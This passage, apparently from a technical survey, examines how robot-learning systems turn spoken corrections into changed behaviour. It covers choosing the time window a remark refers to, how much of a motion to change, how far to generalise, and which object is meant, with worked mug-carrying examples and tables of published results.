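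For each correction, OLAF first prompts GPT-4 to decide whether the remark concerns the gripper, then prompts it for the movement. A smaller model condenses each answer into a fixed format. Liu and colleagues also tried a separate query for each of the 15 steps, which costs about 15 times as much. On Square, separate queries gave 60.7%, compared with 59.0% without them, but results varied by much more than that between training runs. The right direction probably doesn't change much in two seconds, at least on that task.

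Even with a query for every step, the LLM chooses only the action, not the moment, because the window is set before it receives any input. If the person objects to a bad grasp four seconds after it happened, GPT-4 can't move the window further back, and the standard version doesn't give it any state from before the stop.

Suppose the person in the mug run presses stop at 8.2 s and types "too fast there". A two-second window covers 6.2 to 8.2 s, which includes eight fast rows and twelve slow ones. The prompt contains no speeds, and the list of movements has no entry for "slower". The nearest option is a backward movement, which would slow the arm when added to its forward motion. If that movement subtracts 0.20 metres per second, the fast rows drop from 0.40 to 0.20, roughly as the person wanted, but the slow rows drop from 0.15 to −0.05, so the policy learns to back away from the tray.

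### How much the words contributed

Liu and colleagues compared policies that learned from corrections in four simulated tasks. One student with no robotics background typed all the remarks. Short remarks named an object ("Move closer to the cup"), and detailed ones also gave a direction. In another version, GPT-4 received no remark and chose a movement based on the task and the state. The baseline imitated the robot's own runs without relabelling them. Each figure is a success rate averaged over three training runs.

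| What GPT-4 received | Pick Place Can | Threading | Square | Coffee Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no relabelling) | 73.6% | 53.3% | 41.0% | 16.0% |
| Task and state, no remark | 81.3% | 51.0% | 44.0% | 45.3% |
| Task, state and short remark | 82.6% | 51.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Task, state and detailed remark | 84.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% | 51.0% |

Detailed remarks gave the best result on every task, with an average gain of 17.8 percentage points over the baseline. The version without words gained an average of 9.4 points over the four tasks, about half as much. On Coffee Machine, where the robot puts a pod into a machine, the wordless version gained 29.3 points, compared with 35.0 for detailed remarks. On Square it gained only 3.0 points, compared with 18.0, and on Threading it fell slightly below the baseline.

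The wordless version still had the person's stop, which OLAF used to place the window. If the gripper has just missed the pod, GPT-4 can often infer from the positions which way it should have gone. Another possible explanation is that replacing the actions in the window with almost anything sensible helps, because the baseline imitates the actions that made the person press the button. Liu and colleagues didn't test a words-only version that deleted the window instead of overwriting it, so their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

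Short remarks did little better than silence, with an average gain of 11.4 points. Most of the benefit of speaking came from remarks that included the direction, which left the LLM little to interpret. "Too fast there" is more like the short remarks, but even harder to interpret because it doesn't name an object.

Liu and colleagues also tested OLAF on a real arm. Success rose from 12 of 34 attempts (35.3%) to 25 (73.5%) on a task that involved putting two items in a bin, and from 18 (52.9%) to 24 (70.6%) on a task with a drawer and a basket. People could also take over the arm to show it what to do. The baseline learned from the same takeovers, so the gains reflect what relabelling added to physical help. The first gain is hard to attribute to chance, but chance could fairly easily produce the second. Each success rate comes from a single training run.

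### What other learners do with the last two seconds

OLAF's two-second window comes from Sirius, an earlier system with the same lead author (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022, *Robot Learning on the Job*). In Sirius, a person watches a robot arm and takes over with a hand controller when the arm is about to fail. Liu and colleagues found that their operator took two seconds on average to react, or about 15 robot actions, and set the window to 15 steps. Each task had a single operator, but the OLAF paper cites this work for the delay of "an average user".

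The figure may suit OLAF reasonably well, because people press a button before they type. The delay therefore doesn't include the time they need to find words, as it would in a system that counts back from speech onset.

Sirius uses the window very differently from OLAF. It sorts all recorded steps into four classes: human demonstrations, human takeovers, steps just before a takeover, and the robot's other steps. Each class c then gets a weight,

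w(c) = P\*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is its actual share of the data and P\*(c) the share the researchers want it to have. They set P\* to one half for takeovers and to zero for the steps just before them. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's other steps make up the rest. Suppose a record contains 20% demonstrations, 10% takeovers, 5% steps just before a takeover, and 65% other robot steps. Each takeover step then counts five times, each demonstration step once and each ordinary robot step 0.46 times. The last two seconds before a takeover count for nothing.

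When Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues gave the steps before a takeover the same weight as the robot's other steps, performance fell on both simulated tasks. So those steps were worse than average, as the researchers had assumed. They didn't report trying other window lengths, so the result doesn't show that 15 steps was best.

Two older methods don't need a window. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), which was tested on driving, adds only the human's actions to the training data and discards everything the robot did. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue that a policy that no longer trains on its own steps may change its behaviour so much that it makes new mistakes, in places where nobody has shown it how to recover. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps the robot's steps, including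 the ones just before a takeover, but draws half of every training batch from takeovers. If takeovers make up a tenth of the data, each takeover step counts nine times as much as any other step.

The OLAF paper compares these methods on its own four tasks, with human takeovers available. On Threading, HG-DAgger reached 75.0%, IWR 86.7% and Sirius 87.8%. On Coffee Machine, they reached 75.4%, 85.8% and 86.3%. Keeping the robot's own steps therefore made a large difference. Sirius, which cuts out the last 15 of those steps, never beat IWR by more than 1.6 points on any of the four tasks. Adding OLAF's relabelling to Sirius changed the results by less than two points. Liu and colleagues expected little from this combination, because Sirius gives low weight to the same steps that OLAF relabels.

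Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, treat the same two seconds before a person steps in as some of their most useful data. Their system, YAY Robot, has two networks. The high-level network turns camera images into a short instruction, such as "pick up the sponge", and the low-level network turns that instruction into arm movements. When a person sees a problem, they say "stop" and give a correction, which temporarily replaces the high-level network's instruction. The system saves the correction with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before, and retrains the high-level network on this data.

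YAY Robot can keep those two seconds because it doesn't store the robot's actions with them. The high-level network learns which instruction a person gave in that situation, so it doesn't learn to repeat the bad movement. After retraining, the robot began to correct itself with instructions like "open the gripper wider", and its success rate without human help rose by 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on the task and stage. Shi and colleagues didn't test how much the extra two seconds contributed.

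In another part of the project, the researchers do discard the motion before a correction. To train the original networks, human operators steered the arms and described aloud what they were doing. The operators pressed one foot pedal when giving a new instruction and another when correcting their own mistake, and the researchers filtered out the segments that led up to corrections. Each segment runs from one spoken instruction to the next, so the researchers didn't have to assume a reaction time.

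How much a badly placed window matters depends on what a method does with it:

| Method | Treatment of the steps just before the correction | Cost if those steps were fine |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discards them with all the robot's other steps | No more than usual |
| IWR | Keeps them, like the robot's other steps | None |
| Sirius | Gives the last 15 a weight of zero | Loses two seconds of good data |
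| OLAF | Gives the last 15 new actions | Learns wrong actions |
| YAY Robot | Pairs the last two seconds with the person's words | Learns to give the correction when nothing is wrong |

Sirius can use a crude window because the robot has many other good steps to learn from. OLAF and any other system that acts on the content of a remark need a more accurate one.

### Letting the model choose the segment

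Some recent work does let the model choose the moment. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) studies failed runs of VLA policies in simulation, each up to 60 steps long. The researchers turn each run into a timeline that groups consecutive steps in the same phase and lists each group's step range and the start and end values of several quantities. Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the timeline, a video of the run and the original instruction. It reasons about what went wrong and when, selects the critical segments, and writes a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers then watch each run and check whether the correction identifies the cause of the failure.

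About 90% of these corrections use an event to indicate when to act, as in "Lower the gripper further down before closing it." The model receives step numbers but produces a phrase that still makes sense if the next run is slower. This avoids the main weakness of giving the time in seconds.

But the model in that study writes the correction itself, so it never has to work out what someone else meant. It also looks for the cause of a failure, and a person's complaint may not be about a failure. In the mug run, the mug reaches the tray intact, so a model searching for the reason the task failed would find nothing, even though the person has a specific second of motion in mind.

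The timeline could also hide that second if it listed the mug's speed only at the start and end of each phase. It would show 0.15 metres per second at both ends of the carry and omit the 0.40 in the middle. Adding the highest speed in each phase would show the 0.40, but the engineer has to choose which quantities to include before hearing any correction. The video might help if the model can judge speed from it.

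A setup closer to spoken correction would give the model the remark, the time the speech began and the full record of the run, and ask it for the start and end times of the part the remark refers to. Few published systems seem to do this. Most of those described here set the time window by a fixed rule, get the times from the person, or look for a failure without using a remark.

### ARCHITECT: tying the remark to a line of code

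Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, connect corrections to parts of the robot's program instead of to a time. In their system, ARCHITECT, an LLM (Claude Opus 4.6) turns an instruction into code for a robot arm. They prompt the LLM to write a named function, such as "grasp object" or "place on shelf", for every operation that takes more than one command, and then a short main program that calls these functions in order. The main program therefore lists the phases of the task by name, so a remark like "The grasp was too high" clearly refers to the "grasp object" function.

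The robot runs the program and records a trace. A person gives a correction in everyday language after a failure or at the end of the run. The LLM uses the trace to find the line or function call that caused the problem and rewrites the program. It also saves the correction as a "skill", a short document with advice and sample code. It reads all saved skills before writing any later program.

In one case, a participant told the robot to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf". The LLM produced code that lowers the box by up to 25 centimetres, stops when the arm meets a resistance of about 5 newtons, and then opens the gripper. A start and end time can't express "until it touches" the way this code does. If the gripper had let go too early, the recording would contain no moment of contact to point to.

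Chen and colleagues tested ARCHITECT on eight tasks with a real arm, including closing a drawer, folding a cloth and finding a banana under a cloth. An expert could give one correction after each of up to five practice runs, and the final program was then run ten times. It succeeded in 81% of these runs on average. The VLA policy π₀.₅ succeeded in 36%, though it did better on two simple pick-and-place tasks. Code as Policies, an earlier method in which an LLM writes the program in one go, succeeded in 18%. Neither of these methods received corrections, so the gaps partly reflect the extra help ARCHITECT had.

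In a fairer comparison, a VLM wrote the corrections instead of a person, and average success was 38%. Human and VLM corrections did equally well on two simple tasks, but with VLM corrections the robot never managed to put both an apple and bread in a bowl, take bread out of a cluttered box, or move the banana from under the cloth. Chen and colleagues say that people can spot faults the sensors miss. If the depth camera mismeasures the height of a surface, the robot may release an object in mid-air, and a person can see the gap even though every call in the trace looks normal.

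The experiments don't show how much the trace contributed, because every version of ARCHITECT used one. ASPIRE (Li, Luo and colleagues) has the same problem. Its success on a set of simulated tasks rose from 14% to 62% when it gained both an engine that records and reruns code and a library of earlier fixes, but that gain is for both together. Results from ordinary software are mixed. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) cites a study in which adding traces to the prompt helped an LLM repair code in only two of six configurations, while other researchers report gains. Traces may help more with robot code, since its errors often come from a wrong position or a missed grasp that the code alone doesn't show, but that still needs a direct test.

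A trace makes some things easier to refer to. "The second time you tried" matches a particular call, even if the program ran the same line twice. Such repeats are common because ARCHITECT's prompt encourages the LLM to check an action and retry it once. If the user says "from the rim", the LLM can change which part of the cup the grasp function aims for. Once the LLM has changed a line, every later run of the program uses the new version, even if the timing differs.

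ARCHITECT takes corrections after the motion is over, so it can't use when the person started speaking to work out what "there" means. A single call can also cover a long stretch of motion, which makes it harder to refer to one part of it. In the mug run, one command to move to the tray could produce the whole five-second carry, with the path and speed left to a separate motion planner. The trace would then contain one entry for the carry and no separate entry for the fast pass.

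Even if the LLM found the right call, that call might have no speed setting to change. Among the arm and gripper commands that Chen and colleagues list, only the gripper command has one. That suits one of their examples, "close the gripper slowly so the baseball doesn't slip". For "too fast there", the LLM would have to route the mug farther from the glass or add waypoints where the arm must settle before continuing.

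## How much of the motion should the correction change?

Suppose the system has worked out that "too fast there" refers to the mug's pass beside the glass, from 6.0 to 7.0 s. It still has to decide how much of the motion to change, both in this run and in later ones.

### Three scopes for "too fast there"

In this example, the robot halves its speed wherever the correction applies. The carry covers one metre in 5 s, and 40 cm of that metre is beside the glass.

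| Scope | Length of the carry if the robot repeats the run | If someone moves the glass | If someone removes the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0–7.0 s only | 6 s | Slows where the glass used to be | Slows for no reason |
| Whenever the arm is near glass | 6 s | Slows beside the glass | Carries on as before |
| The whole carry | 10 s | Slows everywhere | Slows everywhere |

If nothing on the table changes, the two narrower scopes produce the same motion, so the person can't tell which one the robot has adopted by watching it repeat the run.

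The time window is also harder to apply than it looks. If the robot follows its recorded waypoints and halves its speed from 6.0 to 7.0 s by the clock, the mug covers only 20 cm in that second and makes the other half of the pass at full speed. To avoid this, the robot has to slow all ten recorded steps, which then take 2 s.

"Near glass" needs a distance, which someone or something has to choose. It also doesn't specify whether the arm should slow down when it is empty. The whole carry is the easiest scope to define, but slowing all of it adds five seconds to the run, four of them from stretches that were already slow.

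### Spreading one corrected point along a path

Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, studied a version of this problem in which people corrected a robot arm by hand. A person named one waypoint of a finished path and pushed the arm to where it should have been at that point. The robot then had to guess the rest of the path the person had in mind.

Some earlier work assumed that the person wanted to change only that waypoint. On a smooth path with closely spaced waypoints, changing just one makes the arm jerk. In the mug run, which has ten waypoints a second, moving one waypoint 6 cm away from the glass would send the mug sideways at 0.6 metres per second and then straight back at the same speed.

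Zhang and Dragan instead look for the path ξ̄ that passes through the corrected point q̄ₜ, keeps the original start and end, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original path ξ:

minimise ½‖ξ̄ − ξ‖²_A, subject to ξ̄(t) = q̄ₜ, ξ̄(0) = ξ(0) and ξ̄(T) = ξ(T).

The matrix A defines what "close" means. Write dᵢ for the change at waypoint i. If A adds up the squared changes, Σ dᵢ², the solution with the smallest sum moves only the corrected waypoint. If it adds up the squared differences between neighbouring changes, Σ (dᵢ₊₁ − dᵢ)², the solution with the smallest sum tapers the change evenly towards both ends. A third choice of A spreads the change in roughly a bell curve, whose width σ is set by the engineer.

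Take a path of seven waypoints, and suppose the person moves the middle one 6 cm away from the glass:

| Rule | Change at each waypoint (cm) | Total change (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the corrected waypoint | 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6 |
| Bell curve, σ = 1 waypoint | 0, 0.8, 3.6, 6, 3.6, 0.8, 0 | 14.8 |
| Even taper | 0, 2, 4, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 18 |

All three paths go through the point that the person chose, so the correction alone can't show which one they intended.

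The choice also affects what the robot learns. As in *QuickLAP*, the robot keeps a set of weights **w** on features φ, such as the path's distance from a laptop, and updates them after each correction:

**w**ₙₑw = **w** − β(φ(ξ̄) − φ(ξ)),

where β is the learning rate. The robot therefore learns from a path that it partly made up. If a feature adds up the sideways distance at every waypoint, the even taper changes it three times as much as the single-point rule does. And if the second waypoint is next to a vase, the taper also moves the arm relative to the vase, so the robot draws a conclusion about vases from a correction about a glass.

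This matches Zhang and Dragan's simulation results. Wide spreads worked better in scenes with few objects, while narrow ones worked better in cluttered scenes, where a wide spread was more likely to disturb unrelated features.

The researchers then had 26 students teach a real robot arm to carry a cup low over a table and away from a laptop. Each student gave up to five corrections under the single-point rule and up to five under the even taper. Paths corrected with the taper scored better on the task's criteria, clearly in one table layout but only marginally in the other, and the students rated them as closer to what they had in mind. The researchers had shown everyone an ideal path beforehand, so the study measured how well each rule recovered a given path. People with preferences of their own might have behaved differently.

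Speed changes raise the same problem. If the robot slowed the mug only for the step at 6.5 s, it would brake and speed up again within about 0.2 s, and the jolt could spill the drink.

### How editors that take language set the scope

A spoken correction doesn't supply a corrected waypoint, so the system has to choose which stretch of the motion to change and how to change it. *ExTraCT* (Yow, Garg and colleagues, 2024) uses eight kinds of change: closer to an object, farther from it, or a shift in one of six directions. A small language model measures how similar the remark is to stock phrases, such as "Keep a bigger distance from" followed by an object's name, and the best match determines the kind of change. If no phrase is similar enough, the system can alert the user instead of choosing a change.

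The new path is ξ = ξ₀ + wF, where ξ₀ is the original path, F is a push on each waypoint and w is the strength of the push. For a change relative to an object, such as "stay away from the glass", F pushes only the waypoints within a radius of 0.3 of the object's position, a value the researchers set by trial. For a change in direction, such as "move higher", F pushes every waypoint. The menu of changes has no option for moving only part of the path higher.

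Yow and colleagues compared this method with LaTTe, an earlier neural network trained to turn a path and a remark directly into a new path. Before it processes the remark, LaTTe needs a "locality factor", a number that sets how much of the path to change.

| Test | ExTraCT | LaTTe |
|---|---|---|
| 65,261 examples from LaTTe's own dataset | 89.23% | 73.37% |
| 15 people, 225 corrections in simulation | 88.00% | 55.56% |
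| 5 people, 45 corrections with a real arm | 97.78% | 66.67% |

These figures measure how often the path changed in the right direction, but we can learn little from them about how much of it changed. For an object, the test checks whether the closest waypoint ended up nearer or farther than before, so a path could pass whether it moved at one point or along its whole length. The tests also left out speed, because the main menu had no entry for it. In ten of ExTraCT's 27 failures in simulation, the speaker asked for more than one change, as in "Move away from bottle and then closer to cup", where each half requires changing a different stretch of the path.

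How much of the motion "near the glass" covers also depends on how the system represents the glass. ExTraCT treats every object as a single point. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *GELATO*, fit a simple shape such as a box or cylinder to each object and measure distance from the nearest point on its surface. When they told a robot to move closer to a table, a point-based method lowered the path only near the table's centre, while GELATO lowered it across the whole tabletop. The methods differed in the same way when slowing down around a toy aeroplane. Ten people gave 400 ratings to paths from GELATO and earlier methods, and GELATO's paths had the highest average rating. The representation matters less for a drinking glass, because its surface is only a few centimetres from its centre.

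GELATO also checks each new path against the instruction. If the path fails, the system can enlarge the zone around the object and try again. This makes success more likely, but the final scope of the correction then depends partly on what it took to pass the check.

### Scope as a line of code

In *OVITA*, an LLM writes the code that edits the waypoints, and that code determines how much of the path changes. In one published example, the instruction is "Move closer to the cassette while maintaining a constant speed throughout", and the code moves every waypoint on the path a tenth of the way towards the cassette. The waypoints farthest from the cassette therefore move the most. An extra line of code that skipped distant waypoints would have made the change local.

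Some instructions make clear how much of the motion to change. *OVITA*'s forerunner, *Trajectory Adaptation using Large Language Models*, gives the example "Walk at a distance of at least 10 from the fan", which applies only to waypoints closer than 10. "Stay at a larger distance from the cup" sets no such limit. *OVITA* notes that one user might expect a slight change to the nearby points, while another might expect all the waypoints to shift.

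After the LLM's code has run, an optional optimiser adjusts the result so that the robot can follow it safely. It looks for the path x that minimises

λ_dev ‖x − x_ref‖² + λ_smooth ‖D₁x‖²,

where x_ref is the path from the LLM's code and D₁ takes the difference between each waypoint and the next. The optimiser also enforces a speed limit, keeps the path within the robot's reach and away from obstacles, and can hold the start and end fixed. Each waypoint includes a speed, so the smoothing term penalises sudden changes of speed as well as sudden turns. If the LLM slowed only the ten fast steps in the mug run, the optimiser would blur the edges of the slowdown into the steps on either side. The final scope can therefore differ a little from the one in the code.

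To handle this ambiguity, OVITA shows the user the old and new paths, with a plain-language explanation of the code, and lets them object. The objection can also be ambiguous, because "a bit less" could apply to the original path or the edited one. The researchers therefore added a switch that lets the user choose "original" or "current".

Thirty people, half of them robotics experts, evaluated OVITA's edits to 230 paths with each of three LLMs, for a total of 690 evaluations. One participant looked at each edited path and could give feedback to refine it. A different participant then rated the result from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a success. The success rate was 81.4%, and feedback raised it for all three LLMs. OVITA did better than LaTTe and ExTraCT in a comparison on 150 paths, but it took about 12.3 s per edit, compared with 3.2 s for LaTTe and 0.4 s for ExTraCT. That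 is slightly longer than the whole mug run, so OVITA suits changes between runs better than changes during one.

A second rater judged the results, so people didn't grade their own work. But the instructions came from a dataset, so nobody in the study had meant them in a particular way. If an instruction allowed both a local change and a global one, a rater could reasonably accept either. The 81.4% therefore measures how often the result was a fair reading of the words. Someone who gave an instruction with a definite scope in mind might accept the result less often.

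### Turning "there" into a condition

Editors of this kind change one path. To reuse a correction in later runs, a robot needs a description that still makes sense when the objects have moved. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) describes the fault by how objects are placed relative to one another. Its system works alongside a VLA policy without retraining it. When the policy is about to fail, a person takes control, steers the robot away from the failure, explains the correction (for example, "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate") and says which type of correction it is.

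A VLM identifies the objects and parts that matter, and the system tracks each of them as a set of points in space. The VLM then uses the person's explanation and the movements of these points to write a short program that computes a cost:

C = C_gate × (C_correction + λC_task).

The gate is 1 when the correction is relevant and 0 when it isn't. The correction term grows as the robot does more of what the person objected to. The task term keeps the robot working towards its goal, and λ sets how much the task term counts. In the plate example, the gate could switch on when the mug is close to the plate, and the correction term could measure the mug's tilt. Away from the plate, the correction would add no penalty, so the robot could still tilt the mug to pour.

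In later runs, the VLM finds the same objects again. If the gate multiplied by the correction term exceeds a threshold, the system samples several possible next movements from the policy, predicts where each would take the objects, and picks the one with the lowest cost.

For "too fast there", the gate could be "the mug is within a set distance of the glass", and the correction term could be the mug's speed. "There" would then mean near the glass, wherever the glass is on the table. OopsieRecover would need a small extension for this, because its published cost scores the objects' positions at one instant, and measuring speed requires positions from at least two instants.

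Timing still matters because the system sets the threshold from the steps just before the person took over, using the lowest score among those for which the gate was on. In the mug run, a gate that covers only the fast pass gives a threshold of 0.40 metres per second. If the gate also covers one slow step after the pass, the threshold drops to 0.15, and the robot will slow down near the glass whenever it exceeds its ordinary carrying speed.

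The system checks each program against the recording. The average score must be higher before the takeover than during it, and at least one earlier step must exceed the threshold. If either check fails, the VLM revises the program. These checks can reject a gate that never switches on, but they can't reliably detect one that is too broad. In the mug run, "near any object" would fit the recording as well as "near the glass" if the glass was the only object close to the path. More corrections of the same type help, because one program has to fit them all.

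### Does the condition carry over?

Bahety and colleagues tested the system on three simulated kitchen tasks, with five to eight corrections for each. They ran each method from the starting positions where they had collected the corrections, then with the objects moved, and finally in new kitchens. Retraining the policy with a version of HG-DAgger helped from the original starting positions but not in the other two tests. Their version of OLAF generally did worse still, because the VLM often chose inaccurate movements. OopsieRecover was clearly the best method with moved objects and in new kitchens.

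On a task with a coffee mug, it reached 84% success in 25 unfamiliar arrangements after eight corrections. The version of HG-DAgger that received corrections in batches of ten reached 28%. On a real arm, with three to six corrections per task, OopsieRecover completed 61.0% of the task stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

Another experiment tested a single gate. The researchers gave one correction about hitting the steam handle of a coffee machine, then deliberately drove the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes. Each time, the gate switched on and the robot avoided the handle. This is good evidence that the gate wasn't too narrow, but it doesn't rule out a gate that is too broad, because the gate should have switched on in every trial. However, frequent false alarms would probably have lowered the robot's success on the coffee mug task, which didn't fall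 as the number of corrections rose to 30.

Conditions like these can't cover everything a person might mean. OopsieRecover doesn't represent contact forces or physical properties that the camera can't see. If the person objected to the speed only because the mug was full, a condition based on positions would also slow the robot when the mug was empty.

### Which future situations?

At the narrow extreme, the system does not retain the correction. Kwon and colleagues replay each correction as given, so the user must give a new one for every new task or change in the workspace. They call the missing step "intent propagation", which means retaining what a correction expresses and applying it beyond the original situation.

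An LLM can reword a correction so that it applies more generally. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the complaint "you hit the table while you were moving" can become advice to stay at a safe height above the table. The system, MEMO, stores such advice and can retrieve it for any task. It later groups related corrections from different people, condenses each group, and drops advice that conflicts with code that has already worked.

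Twenty people gave 224 corrections to MEMO on 20 simulated tasks. On five new tasks, MEMO succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 42% for a version that skipped the grouping. When the task was to pour from a can, the ungrouped version retrieved corrections unrelated to pouring and succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 100% for the full system. On a real arm, where people could add corrections during the test, the overall success rates were closer, at 88% for the full system and 84% for the ungrouped version. Each task had only five attempts, so the result for any one task is rough.

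An LLM that generalises from one remark has to guess which feature of the scene mattered. In an example from *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of the table, and a person says "Not there." The person may want drinks kept away from laptops or away from edges. If someone then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the original spot is fine under the laptop rule but still wrong under the edge rule.

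The "scope ladder" method uses later feedback to determine how widely to apply earlier feedback. If the robot has already received a verdict on the same action in an almost identical situation, it uses that verdict. Otherwise it combines three predictions of whether the action will be acceptable, one each from similar past cases, a list of about 1,800 possible rules, and a simple statistical model that can pick up patterns missing from the list. It gives more weight to the sources that predicted earlier verdicts well. The feedback is only yes or no, so the method never has to interpret a sentence.

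Zhang and colleagues tested the ladder on 150 simulated sites, scoring an acceptable action 1, an unacceptable one −1, and holding off 0. In new situations, the ladder averaged 0.564 per decision, and a method that only recalled similar cases averaged 0.490. When situations repeated, the averages were 0.650 and 0.597. A separate test of the components showed that the rules produced the gain in new situations, while giving priority to memory produced the gain in repeated ones. So a robot may do better by keeping both a narrow and a broad version of a correction than by choosing one when the person speaks.

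The ladder did less well when the person's requirements changed without notice. In a small simulated comparison, it completed 96 of 120 jobs acceptably, and an agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol with its own memory and editable rules completed 94. But in the 30 jobs after a change, the ladder completed 21 and chose nine wrong actions, while the agent completed 23 and chose four. Such changes are common at home. For example, someone who replaces the glass with a plastic cup may no longer mind how fast the mug goes past, and probably won't think to tell the robot.

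## Which object, or which aspect of the motion, is being corrected?

A person who says "too fast there" identifies speed as the problem. In many corrections, though, the person doesn't specify whether the problem is which object the robot took, where it put the object or how it moved.

### Why "not that one" is harder than "the red one"

If three mugs stand on a table and a person says "the red one", the robot can identify the mug from just the words and a picture of the table. The meaning of "not that one" also depends on what the robot was doing. The phrase doesn't describe the mug, so the robot can't check its guess against the words, and even a correct guess rules out only one of the three.

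*PoseRefer* (Deichler, 2026) measured how much harder it is to identify an object when the speaker doesn't name it. It used data from pairs of people talking and gesturing in virtual rooms with 42 to 61 objects each. Phrases such as "that one" made up 48% of their references. A small model given only the words picked the right object for 37.4% of full noun phrases but only 17.3% of phrases like "that one". When the model also received the speaker's arm, head and body directions, the figures rose to 45.2% and 23.3%. Body direction alone did about equally well on both kinds of phrase, so the gap comes from the wording. An LLM might do better on both, but it would still lack the object's name in phrases like "that one".

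When someone corrects a robot, the position of its gripper can show which object they mean, as a pointing hand would. In a game from *Yes, this Way!* (Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2023), one program describes a puzzle piece and another learns to move a gripper to it. As the gripper moves, the first program makes comments such as "yes, this way" or "not this piece", which the second has to interpret from the gripper's position. These comments raised the success rate from 73.2% to 93.9% when the opening description gave priority to the piece's position, and from 15.1% to 79.9% when it mentioned position only as a last resort.

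Part of that gain came from praise and directions, so it doesn't show how much corrections like "not this piece" help on their own. The comments also came as soon as the gripper was over a piece, so "this" never referred to an earlier one, as it might when a person speaks a second late.

A system can also miss the "not" and take "not that one" as "that one". *CompCPZ* (2026) includes a test with instructions to go near one of several things but avoid a particular one. A baseline planner with no way to represent "not" silently dropped the exclusion and chose an excluded target in 59 of 400 trials. All 59 errors came from the 200 trials in which the excluded thing was also among the listed options. Spoken corrections resemble those trials, because "not that one" always excludes one of the options, usually the one the robot ranked first.

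### Three mugs and two readings

Suppose a person asks for their mug. Based on past mornings, the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to the red mug, 0.3 to the blue and 0.2 to the white. The gripper brushes the blue mug on its way and then takes the red one. The person says "not that one".

If "that one" is the red mug, its probability drops to zero. The robot divides the probabilities of the other two mugs by their total, 0.5, which gives 0.6 for blue and 0.4 for white. If "that one" is the blue mug, the same calculation gives 0.71 for red and 0.29 for white.

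Now suppose that, after hearing the words, the robot sees a 0.25 chance that they meant the blue mug and a 0.75 chance that they meant the red. Its new beliefs are the weighted average of the two results:

P(red) = 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.71 ≈ 0.18

P(blue) = 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.45

P(white) = 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.29 ≈ 0.37

| What the robot assumes | Red | Blue | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
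| "That one" is the red mug | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "That one" is the blue mug | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 for the red mug, 0.25 for the blue | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The blue mug is the best guess whether the robot is sure that "that one" meant the red mug or only 75% sure. But at 75%, blue's lead over white shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08, and blue is more likely to be wrong than right. Asking a short question might then be better for the person than making another attempt.

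The 0.25 must be the robot's estimate after considering the words. If it came from the timing alone, the robot would need to adjust it, because people are more likely to reject a mug they don't want. The robot originally believed that the blue mug was unwanted with probability 0.7 and the red mug with probability 0.5. The probability that the person meant the blue mug would then rise to 0.25 × 0.7 / (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.5), or about 0.32, and the probability that they want the red mug would be 0.23.

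A timing error of about a second can make the robot rule out the wrong mug. Suppose the gripper brushed the blue mug at 3.0 s and closed on the red one at 4.0 s, and the person began to speak at 4.5 s. A system that assumes a delay of 1 to 2 s looks between 2.5 and 3.5 s and finds the blue mug. If it treats that as certain, it rules out blue, raises red from 0.50 to 0.71 and keeps hold of the mug the person just rejected. The same assumed delay worked well for "too fast there", where a poor guess would have meant choosing the wrong second of motion.

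The robot could avoid this by also considering what it is doing now. It is still holding the red mug, but its contact with the blue one is over, so the person has more reason to object to the red mug.

### Corrections that follow a visible misunderstanding

When the robot takes the red mug, it also shows the person how it understood the request. Researchers who study conversation call a correction at this point a third-position repair. The speaker asks for something, the listener's response reveals a misunderstanding, and the speaker corrects it. To make sense of "not that one", the robot needs the request, its own response and the correction, because it has to answer the original request again.

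*Repairs in a Block World* (Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi, 2024) introduces a test of this skill called BlockWorld-Repairs. Online workers told a simulated robot which of ten unmarked blocks to move and where to put it. The robot pointed to a block or a place, and the workers corrected it when it was wrong. The resulting 795 dialogues contain 629 corrections about the block and 635 about the place.

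During data collection, the robot always went to the correct block or place after a correction, even when the remark was unclear. The researchers therefore had 22 other people take the robot's role to test whether a listener could understand the remarks. They compared these people with GPT-4o, which had no training on the task, and with two smaller vision-language models, LLaVA 1.5 and Idefics2, which they had trained on it.

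| | Right block from the instruction | Right block after a correction | Distance from the right place, instruction only | Distance after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 75% | 3.64 blocks | 2.77 blocks |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 50% | 4.30 blocks | 2.58 blocks |
| LLaVA, trained | 16% | 60% | 4.63 blocks | 4.82 blocks |
| Idefics2, trained | 21% | 43% | 5.52 blocks | 5.80 blocks |

A bare "not that one" rules out one of ten blocks, which raises the chance that a random guess is right only from 10% to 11%. Most of the improvement must therefore come from other details in the corrections, such as "the block to the right". People still chose the wrong block a quarter of the time after a correction, so some corrections were probably too vague for any listener.

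Corrections about places didn't help the two trained models, while GPT-4o ended up slightly closer to the right place than people did. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues point out that a target place is often a gap between objects, and that the trained models had learned to locate visible objects. The word "there" raises the same difficulty when it refers to an empty part of the table.

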